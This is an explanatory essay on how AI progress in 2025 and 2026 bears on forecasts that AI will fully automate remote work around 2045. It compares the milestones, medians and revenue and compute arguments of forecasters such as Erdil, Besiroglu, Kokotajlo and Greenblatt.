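# How AI progress in 2025 and 2026 bore on forecasts of full automation around 2045

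## Settle which milestone a forecast is about

Full automation of remote work means AI that can do every task a person can do from a computer. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. In the April 2025 podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu when they expected a "drop-in remote worker replacement". Erdil answered "around 2045". Besiroglu asked whether that meant an AI able to do everything people do remotely or only most of it. Erdil said he meant "literally everything", and Besiroglu said he expected that sooner than Erdil did "by five years or by 20%". Twenty per cent of a twenty-year wait is four years, so his forecast was around 2040 or 2041.

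Many people working on AI in San Francisco expected full automation of remote work within a few years. Forecasters with "long timelines" put the even-odds date for it in the 2040s or later, and those with "short timelines" put it around 2035 or earlier. These labels don't specify the exact date or the milestone. Patel changed both in the episode's title, using thirty years where Erdil had said twenty, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions) where the question had been about remote work.

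### Who the forecasters are

Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded the company Mechanize in 2025. Erdil and Besiroglu came from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI and publishes forecasts, which Besiroglu co-founded. Barnett was a staff researcher there and had earlier worked as a data scientist at the forecasting site Metaculus, according to his profile on the job board Welcome to the Jungle.

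Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI laboratories. Each environment simulates a piece of real work, such as adding a feature to an application or debugging one. The laboratory's model attempts the task, the environment grades the result, and the grade is the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to repeat what scored well. The company began with software engineering and says its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Patel invests in the company, which he disclosed when he published the interview.

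All three have a financial interest in how people see the automation of work, though it is hard to say which way that pushes their dates. A seller of training environments benefits if laboratories believe that AI will eventually do office work and that today's models need far more practice at it. A date around 2045 is consistent with both beliefs. Erdil gave an even longer figure, about 40 years, in November 2023, well before the company existed, which is evidence against reading the forecast as salesmanship.

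That interest has since changed. In August 2026 Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for the people and technology of Mechanize, which had about 35 staff, according to four people familiar with the talks who spoke to Business Insider. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* repeats their account. The talks ended in a hiring deal, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a summary of a 12 September Business Insider report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind since August, so he has made any forecasts since then as an employee of a company that builds and sells AI models. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize continues without its founding team, with Guive Assadi as chief executive. IT之家 did not report a final price or name a new employer for Erdil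 or Barnett.

### The milestones that people confuse

Even careful forecasters slide from one milestone to another in conversation. When Patel remarked that the models were almost there, Erdil objected that he could not ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to pick up a cup. Patel reminded him that they were discussing remote work, and Erdil changed his example to booking a flight.

The narrowest of the common milestones is the Automated Coder, which covers one occupation at a handful of firms. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers could still be useful at that point, and the company could still employ all of them.

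Automated AI research is a more demanding milestone. It requires AI that carries out the whole cycle of work by which a laboratory produces better AI, including choosing what to try next. Many short-timeline forecasts depend on this milestone. As Patel described their reasoning to his guests, nobody needs to automate all remote work directly, because it is enough to automate the research that makes smarter AI, and the smarter AI will do the rest. The extreme case is called a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own software research so much that progress explodes without matching growth in computing hardware. Someone who accepts this argument will treat the Automated Coder as an early sign that full automation of remote work is near. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the argument, chiefly because they think research depends on computing hardware as well as on thought, and they think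 the two milestones could be decades apart.

Several public forecasts use "AGI" to mean quite different things. On Metaculus, where anyone can register a prediction, two questions get most of the attention. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a Turing test (a judge converses with it and tries to tell it from a person), do well on a test of common-sense language and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The one on the "first general AI system" requires a system that can pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score high on set knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a model car from instructions. Assembling the car requires robotics, which full automation of remote work does not. Neither question requires a system to do a job, so a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to replace an office worker.

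The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), sets a stricter test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Erdil's test covers a similar range of work but requires only that AI be able to do the job.

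Full automation of labour is a later and harder milestone because it adds all paid physical work, which requires capable robots. Every other milestone here describes what AI can do or how much a company relies on it, but fast growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) also depends on whether firms adopt AI, supply chains keep up and people buy the results.

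| Milestone | What it demands | Who forecasts it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Automated AI research | AI does the whole cycle of research that produces better AI | AI Futures Project, among others with short timelines |
| "Weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game | Metaculus users |
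| "First general AI system" | One system passes a longer Turing test and set knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car | Metaculus users |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The institute's experts and superforecasters |
| Full automation of remote work | AI can do every task that a person can do from a computer | Erdil and Besiroglu, in conversation with Patel |
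| Full automation of labour | AI and robots can do all paid work, physical work included | A long-term goal of Mechanize, without a date |
| Fast GDP growth | The economy grows by more than 5% a year for a couple of years running, or by more than 30% a year | Erdil and Barnett, in conversation at Epoch |

### One forecaster, several dates

Not long before the interview with Patel, Erdil and Barnett compared their timelines on Epoch's own podcast. Barnett thought the two of them were at opposite ends of the range of opinion inside the institute. Erdil suggested comparing how long they expected it to take until GDP, in the United States or the world, grew faster than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. He estimated about 35 years, and Barnett estimated 10 to 15. For growth above 30% a year, Barnett estimated 20 years or slightly more.

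Comparing forecasts for different thresholds can easily be misleading. Erdil and Barnett both gave forecasts for the 5% threshold, and Erdil himself described the gap between them as nearly threefold. Comparing Erdil's 35 years with Barnett's 20 makes the gap look less than twofold, because Barnett's 20 is for the 30% threshold.

Erdil then gave a date for a different milestone, AI that can do any job that could in principle be done remotely, including jobs that people don't do remotely today. He said this was maybe 30 years away, down from 40 in November 2023. Patel had asked about this milestone, but 30 years from early 2025 is about 2055, not 2045. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, which draws on a New York Times interview, gives a third version, in which Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI agents to be able to handle any computer-based job in 20 to 30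 years, and Barnett in 10 to 20. The 20-to-30-year range covers both of Erdil's earlier answers.

Erdil was probably rounding, rather than changing his mind by a decade within a few weeks. "About 2045" is too imprecise to support a claim that some result should have moved it by two or three years.

Definitions do not explain the whole disagreement, though. The 2023 figure came from a written dialogue in which Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster of AI progress, all considered the same question about remote jobs. Erdil recalls that his timeline was roughly ten times as long as Kokotajlo's, with Cotra's in between.

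### Medians and conditional medians

Most of these dates are medians. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, so a person can have a distant median and still take an early arrival seriously. Erdil, for example, first gave a 20% or 25% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by the end of the 2020s, assuming that computing power is basically what drives AI progress. When Barnett questioned that assumption, he lowered the figure to perhaps 15%. The lower figure would follow if he thought the assumption was about 60% likely to be right and saw almost no chance otherwise, since 60% of 25% is 15%. Erdil and Barnett agreed that the chance of a great economic transformation is concentrated in the next ten years or so, because computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate for much longer than that.

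The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for a conditional median, the median year of AGI if AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose a panellist thinks there is an 80% chance that it will. The year they name is then the year by which they think AGI has a 40% chance of existing, half of 80%. Their ordinary median, the year by which that chance reaches 50%, comes later, so comparing the conditional figure with Erdil's 2045 makes the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

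Barnett's longer date for 30% growth has a related cause. He put the capabilities needed for such growth at 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less, but was only 70% to 80% sure that they would produce it. If the probability is 75% and any such growth follows at once, the chance of 30% growth by a given year is three quarters of the chance that the capabilities exist by then. It reaches 50% only when the chance of the capabilities reaches 67%. That can easily be five or more years after the chance of the capabilities reaches 50%, so the same beliefs about AI can give a much later date for 30% growth than for the capabilities.

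### How a result moves a forecast

Forecasters on both sides say that new results "update" them, and simple arithmetic determines how large the update should be. Suppose someone puts 30% on full automation of remote work coming soon and 70% on its coming around 2045, and then an AI system gets a high score on a difficult test. How far the score should shift those odds depends on how probable it was under each possibility.

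A forecast might start with a weight of 0.3 on automation coming soon and 0.7 on it coming around 2045. If a result had a probability of 0.8 under the first view and 0.4 under the second, the weight on "soon" rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46%. If the probabilities were instead 0.9 and 0.8, it rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%. The second result was more probable under either view and might well be more impressive to watch, but it moves the forecast by only about three points because it was likely under both views.

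The starting weights matter too. A reader who began with 80% on "soon" would go to about 89% after the first result. This reader and the one who began at 30% have both correctly raised their weight on "soon" after the same evidence, but they still disagree.

Failures are evidence too. If the first result had not come by the date it was expected, its absence would have had a probability of 0.2 under "soon" and 0.6 under "around 2045", and the 30% probability of "soon" would fall to 12.5%. Published forecasts seldom give enough numbers for an exact calculation, but they often show which kind of case a result belongs to. Erdil told Patel that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, and called this a very simple task. Success at booking flights could therefore be only weak evidence against his date.

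The calculation also has to be about the right milestone. If AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, that is strong evidence about the Automated Coder, because we would not expect to see it if that milestone were decades away. Its weight as evidence about full automation of remote work depends on how probable it would be if the date were 2045. A forecaster who expected AI to automate coding early and the rest of office work late would already have considered it quite probable.

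## Set out each side's argument and the tests it accepted in advance

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published on 26 April 2025, Erdil (2025) explained why he expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years. He also gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. With a median around 2045, that leaves 20% for the decade from 2035 to 2045 and 50% for later. He therefore thought full automation more likely in the first ten years than in the second ten.

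Erdil knew that his date would look early to most people and late to people in AI. The economist William Nordhaus still thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything within two or three years. Erdil mainly disputed the short dates, arguing that revenue trends point to roughly a decade even without a slowdown, that AI will probably not speed up its own research enough to beat those trends, and that AI workers will need far more computing hardware than the world has.

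### The revenue trend

People with short timelines often argue that AI has improved enormously in five years and has little further to go. Erdil objected that this extrapolates a trend without saying which one. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and extrapolating the share of US income that goes to workers would put full automation a century or more away. He chose the revenue of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, because the company reports it every quarter and it includes sales to every kind of buyer.

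He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

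Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. If that figure doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Erdil doubted that the doubling would last. Since the start of 2023, Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter, and at that linear pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He also noted that the revenue of the world's internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. He thought AI revenue would most plausibly follow a path between steady doubling and linear growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

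The size of that fall matters a great deal. If the growth rate falls by a fraction *s* at each doubling, each doubling takes *r* = 1/(1 − *s*) times as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, *n* doublings take (*r*ⁿ − 1)/(*r* − 1) years. Getting from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes about 7.6 doublings, which gives these waits:

| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Years from $100 billion to $20 trillion |
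|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (growth in a straight line) | about 200 |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% affects the date, but that allowing for any slowdown would still give a forecast of several decades. In the table, however, a fall of 10% per doubling adds only three or four years. The wait also depends on the starting pace. With a 30% fall, it drops from 33 years to 20 only if the first doubling takes about seven months. The revenue trend is compatible with a median of 20 years, but also with 11 or 33, and choosing among them requires a judgement about how fast new industries slow down.

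Kokotajlo had rejected that kind of judgement before. In a November 2023 dialogue, which Habryka summarised in *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil thought Kokotajlo left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that nobody halves the slope of a steady trend as a precaution, and gave the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Erdil's examples in 2025 are a fair answer to this, because growth in internet revenue did slow down and Nvidia's growth rate was already falling.

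The $20 trillion threshold is also open to question, because it assumes that sellers of AI collect the whole wage bill. If competition left them a tenth of it, the threshold would be $2 trillion, which revenue would reach in a little over four years if it kept doubling at a steady pace, or in under nine if the growth rate fell 30% with each doubling. A reader who commented on Sharmake's copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces, and had found very little evidence that recent AI systems had automated any work. If chip buyers are overspending, revenue could keep doubling for years without bringing full automation closer.

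### Whether AI can speed up its own research

Forecasters who expect full automation within a few years need a reason for progress to rise far above the revenue trend. They usually cite a software-only singularity, which requires AI to become superhuman at coding and research well before it can do other remote work. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner.

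Erdil gave this about a 10% chance within ten years. He would count it only if progress in AI algorithms sped up tenfold for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing hardware no more than doubled.

He had several reasons for the low figure. A researcher's job involves a lot of messy detail besides writing code and reasoning about results, so he expected it to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Experiments also require chips and data, so multiplying the researchers alone would soon leave them short of both. He also doubted that software progress could continue at its usual pace without more hardware, because many of the important techniques work only at large scale and finding them takes large-scale experiments.

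Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He thought a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if they failed. His overall estimate of 10% implies that he gave the arguments roughly a one-in-five chance of failing, assuming he saw almost no chance of a singularity if they held.

Patel put the opposing case to both men. AI companies are getting far more computing power every year anyway, perhaps ten times as much by 2027, and AI researchers would find ways to run AI more cheaply, as people already had. Besiroglu agreed that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. Cheaper models would allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips and make experiments cheaper, so the shortage that Erdil worried about would ease as research went on.

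Besiroglu thought this was a decent way to frame the problem but doubted the result. Economists who study research find that past discoveries make researchers more productive but also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. His own work with colleagues on several kinds of software gave ambiguous estimates of which effect is stronger, even assuming that only research effort matters. He also thought hardware mattered a lot. Traditional software has improved at about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware. AI software improved at a similar rate until deep learning, when its progress sped up at the same time as spending on computing power. Many of the best-known advances came from laboratories with the most chips and made better use of those chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, became popular partly because it lets chips do more work in parallel.

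Patel was not persuaded that this showed cause and effect, because OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. He also cited Kokotajlo's survey of AI researchers, who said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. In a simple model where progress is computing power raised to a fixed exponent, that answer implies an exponent of about one third. Extra research effort would then keep adding to progress however little hardware there was, which is close to what a software-only singularity requires.

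Erdil replied that the survey measures the wrong thing, because one researcher with a thirtieth of the chips still benefits from better-equipped colleagues' discoveries, and nobody has run the experiment on the whole industry. He added that a shortage of either input can hold research back, so a badly run laboratory with many chips can lose to a good one with few. The cube root describes small departures from today's mix of people and chips. It gives little information about a laboratory with ten thousand times as much research effort and the same hardware.

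Besiroglu called the existing data "really quite poor" and wanted laboratories to publish what happens when they give teams different amounts of hardware. He thought even that would not settle the question, because laboratories rarely try very lopsided mixes of researchers and hardware, which are inefficient. He also said that if AGI arrived in 2027, a software-only singularity would quite probably be the reason, since hardware could not have grown enough by then. Anyone who rules out such a singularity should therefore consider AGI that early very unlikely.

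Erdil expected growth to become explosive, but only after AI had taken over much of the economy and was producing more chips, data and equipment. He and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI's economic effect would come mostly from automating ordinary jobs. On that view, explosive growth would follow broad automation, so it could not make that automation happen sooner.

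### Slow agents and the count of human brains

Erdil's remaining argument concerned how much hardware AI workers would need. It starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Besiroglu gave Patel an evolutionary explanation. People have played chess and done formal mathematics for a very short time, so evolution has hardly optimised the brain for either, and machines overtook people at them quickly. Machines struggle with sight, movement and acting in a changing world, which evolution has had far longer to work on.

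He concluded that competitive programming tests are a weaker guide to engineering ability in AI models than in people. In early 2025, the strongest model at programming contests was not the one that helped programmers most.

Patel used the same evolutionary reasoning to argue that AI should learn to plan quickly. Animals do not make long plans in unfamiliar settings, he said, so planning must be a recent human ability. Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals and already have much of what a worker needs. He thought people had pulled ahead largely because language and culture let them learn from each other's experience. The blogger Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, found this reply absurd. He added that if AI needed only the abilities of animals, computer vision and robotics were already well on the way to supplying them.

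Erdil expected the paradox to affect how much AI costs to run. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at searching the web and writing a report, as OpenAI's Deep Research does. As AI takes on tasks closer to those evolution optimised people for, its advantage in speed and price should keep shrinking. He therefore assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced.

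Erdil measured computing power in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. He put one human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which makes 8 × 10²⁴ for eight billion brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year, which Erdil called generous, would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year. That is about 10²⁶ per second, or roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equal to about four million brains.

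Erdil's calculation is rough in ways that favour a late date. It counts every brain in the world, though his question concerned only people who could work remotely. He also acknowledged that nobody knows whether AI will use its hardware better or worse than brains do.

A more basic problem is that the calculation estimates how much work AI could take over worldwide, while the milestone requires only that AI be able to do every remote task, which a handful of copies could show. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separated the two in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, where he counted AI as able to automate most remote white-collar jobs even if there were not enough chips to automate all of them at once. The revenue threshold has the same problem, because AI could be able to do the work before it is used widely enough to earn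 $20 trillion. Part of the gap between Erdil's date and the earlier ones may therefore come from the time it takes to build the hardware and sell the service.

Erdil also considered the objection that a company can train a model once, run any number of copies, and put them to work on the best-paid jobs first. He replied that AI already has these advantages and they do not show up in revenue. AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip at the time, or its equivalent. That is close to world output per person, and revenue per chip had not risen since the launch of ChatGPT, although the models had improved dramatically. He said he would not be surprised if it fell by the end of the decade. Revenue per chip is an imperfect measure, though, because competition can hold down prices while the work becomes more valuable.

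### Besiroglu's count of capabilities

Besiroglu reached a similar date by counting major new AI capabilities. He told Patel that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. He counted about three new capabilities in that time. AI learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language well, and then to reason abstractly, including in code and mathematics. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude, or one every three years.

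He then listed what an AI might still need to do a remote worker's job, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as a person does. At the old rate, three more capabilities would take about nine more orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu thought compute could grow by three or four before training and its power supply took up a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for one more capability at roughly the old pace, and the others would have to wait for a larger economy or new ideas.

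The count of missing capabilities is easy to dispute because it depends on how one divides them up. Someone who saw reasoning and independent action as one capability would count fewer. Zvi objected that the last few orders of magnitude would go further than the first ones, because algorithms were becoming more efficient and researchers were finding other ways to get AI to do long tasks.

Patel made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that turning a raw language model into a chatbot took about 1% more computing power and teaching it to reason also took only a small fraction, so getting it to act independently might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that these steps look small only because of what came before them. Somebody who set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips and tens of trillions of words of text. He thought researchers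 might well find a simple way to get models to act independently in three to five years, after a lot of less visible work. Erdil recalled that AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess without human examples, had also looked like the basis for general intelligence until people tried to apply it to mathematics.

### The case in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, describes the course of events that Erdil thought unlikely, in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and the research produces AI that can do everything else. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecast when that sequence would begin, with a leading company building a "superhuman coder". It defined this as AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the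 company's best engineer. This definition is stricter than that of the Automated Coder. It covers writing and running experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth doing.

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. On Greenblatt's reading, AI's abilities six months later fall between those of a superhuman AI researcher and those of a worker that can do any remote job. Most of the argument with Erdil concerns those six months, because that is when AI speeds up its own research.

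Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date of the superhuman coder in two ways. One extends the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured in early 2025. In March 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks of about a month and a half, or some 250 working hours, which is a thousand times as long and takes ten doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that task length was doubling every 4.5 months, so at a steady pace the ten doublings would take 45 months, ending in late 2028.

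They also thought the doublings might get shorter. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each would take 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings would then take about 29 months and finish in August 2027. Both gave only a 10% chance that doublings would get longer. In his revenue forecast, Erdil assumes that each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last. The two forecasts extrapolate different quantities, but much of the disagreement over dates is about whether this kind of progress speeds up or slows down.

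Lifland and Jurkovic's other method starts from RE-Bench, a METR test in which people and AI do fixed AI research tasks and a program scores the results. They then added the time AI would need to go from passing that test to doing an engineer's real job. That job also involves working with very large codebases, handling several related projects at once, and doing it all cheaply and quickly.

One of the gaps is close to Erdil's complaint that real research is messy. To close it, AI must be able to work from a vague description, without ready-made tests of whether it has succeeded. Lifland thought this would take about six months at the 2024 pace of progress, and Jurkovic three. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the same document, thought it would take about 18 months.

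In *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that forecasting by listing gaps has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Someone replied that this was a fair warning, but that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real job.

Jurkovic's overall median date for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and, as Schwarz explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. All of them still called 2027 one of the most likely single years. After criticism, Lifland revised his models in May 2025, which moved their medians about two years later, to 2029 and 2030. All of these forecasts leave out wars, pandemics, government slowdowns and serious supply problems.

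Greenblatt expected AI to speed up its own research eventually, but he thought the step from coding to everything else would be slower than in the scenario. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because engineering is just one part of research. He thought it might take another one to four years after AI fully automates engineering at AI companies to reach the broader abilities that Anthropic had forecast. He still considered AI with those abilities more likely than not within ten years.

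### Tests that the long-timeline side named

Patel asked Besiroglu what would show that he was wrong. Besiroglu said his view would change substantially if an AI could download a Steam game released after its training ended, so that no guides or discussions of it could be in its training data, and play it through to the end. Doing so would combine long memory, sight, reasoning and independent action. Erdil added that most games are not very hard for people. When Patel mentioned that Claude had been playing an old Pokémon game, Erdil replied that the model had learned about the game from the internet and still got stuck in one cave for 48 hours.

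Games had also come up as a shared test in 2023. Habryka recorded that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose forecasts included both ends of the range, would all move substantially towards shorter timelines if an AI trained on one genre of video game could then very quickly learn to play another.

Besiroglu also said he would update quite a lot if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion a year. Patel had asked about $100 billion, which he described as the threshold for AGI in OpenAI's contract. Besiroglu put the chance of reaching $100 billion at about 40% and said that doing so would not change his view much. The test is hard to apply because he named no year for either figure, and reaching $500 billion in 2027 would mean something quite different from reaching it in 2040. Erdil compared AI revenue to spending on oil, which runs to trillions without leading people to conclude that oil is about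 to transform the economy again.

Other statements were closer to expectations than to tests, such as Erdil's forecast that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. He also asked whether any reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, had ever come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. He had not seen one, and said it could be as small as something fit for the mathematics page of a Sunday magazine. Patel pointed out that such models had existed for only about six months, but Besiroglu thought that was long enough, given how much mathematics they had produced. Neither guest said how much a counterexample would change his view.

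Erdil proposed a slower test in his essay, saying he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year or faster for the next eight years. This can be checked each year, though no single year could settle the matter. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI gave dated probabilities that AI would complete particular tasks from his own work. One task was to rebuild the interactive web interface for an economic model with over forty parameters, well enough that he would want to use it. He said that even success would not mean he expected to lose his job by early 2029.

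Besiroglu and Barnett had made an earlier bet on such tests in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, wagering at even odds that no more than one of a list of events would happen by 1 January 2026. The events, as quoted on the question page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge) and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023.

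### Tests for the short-timeline side

The RE-Bench benchmark is the closest thing *AI 2027* has to a scheduled test. In early 2025 the best AI score was about 0.6, and the typical person scored 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which would beat about 95% of human attempts. Extrapolating from past scores put saturation in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% range for it was August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland's extended to January 2031.

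Anthropic's forecast was earlier than most. In a March 2025 blog post, the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In the recommendations to the White House that the post discussed, Anthropic wrote only that such AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Amodei had also said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought the share of code was a poor measure because it does not show how much faster the work gets done.

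He tried to make the larger forecast testable. He interpreted powerful AI as being able to run AI research almost without human help, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI was obviously unable to do any of these by the start of July 2027, he wrote, the forecast would be "clearly falsified". He gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. He also noted that Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so it was unclear whether the company meant a probability of at least 50% or one nearer 25%. If powerful AI did not arrive by then, that would be much weaker evidence against a 25% forecast.

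Waiting until mid-2027 to test the forecast would be awkward if it was right, so Greenblatt worked out what signs should come before powerful AI in March 2027, mainly by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to about 60% of its length. Anthropic had not endorsed these interim predictions.

| Date | Speed-up of engineers at AI companies | What AI should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
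| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Full automation, or nearly | Do the work of research engineers faster than people and on a much larger scale |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Do AI research with almost no human help |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks of nearly a day. He wrote that in that case he would move his own forecast slightly later, and Anthropic should admit that its forecast was wrong. If the June 2026 row came true, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% and put his median at the start of 2031, which is later than Anthropic's date but about 14 years earlier than Erdil's.

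## Weigh reasoning models and new mathematics

Developers train reasoning models with the same reinforcement learning that Mechanize's environments serve, using many problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding the reasoning that leads to right answers. The method suits mathematics and code because a computer can check a numerical answer or run a test. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, said that METR and others consider dense feedback the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. AI companies also concentrated on code because programmers are expensive and the companies want to automate their own research. They have not published how much of the resulting skill carries over to work that a computer cannot check.

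### Progress on benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines an AI model's results on about 40 benchmarks from many fields into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and o1, an early reasoning model from December 2024, at 142.3. In September 2026 it scored OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at 167. The top score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1 and by 24.7 in the 21 months after it.

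The size of the speed-up depends on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Wiblin put the speed-up at two to three times from September 2024, though he noted that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller increase. There is less evidence that progress kept accelerating. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024.

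On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Claude Mythos Preview model represented about six months' progress in three. Over the next two months, while Anthropic turned that model into Mythos 5, progress returned to its old pace, even though the company's researchers were using Mythos in their work. Wiblin thought the earlier jump most likely came from the model's size. Anthropic had trained it from scratch, reportedly at about five times the size of its predecessor, which would produce one jump rather than a lasting acceleration. He added that two data points two months apart could not settle the matter.

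Scores in mathematics rose much more sharply. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

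These scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the answer key may have lowered some models' scores in 2025, but they cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

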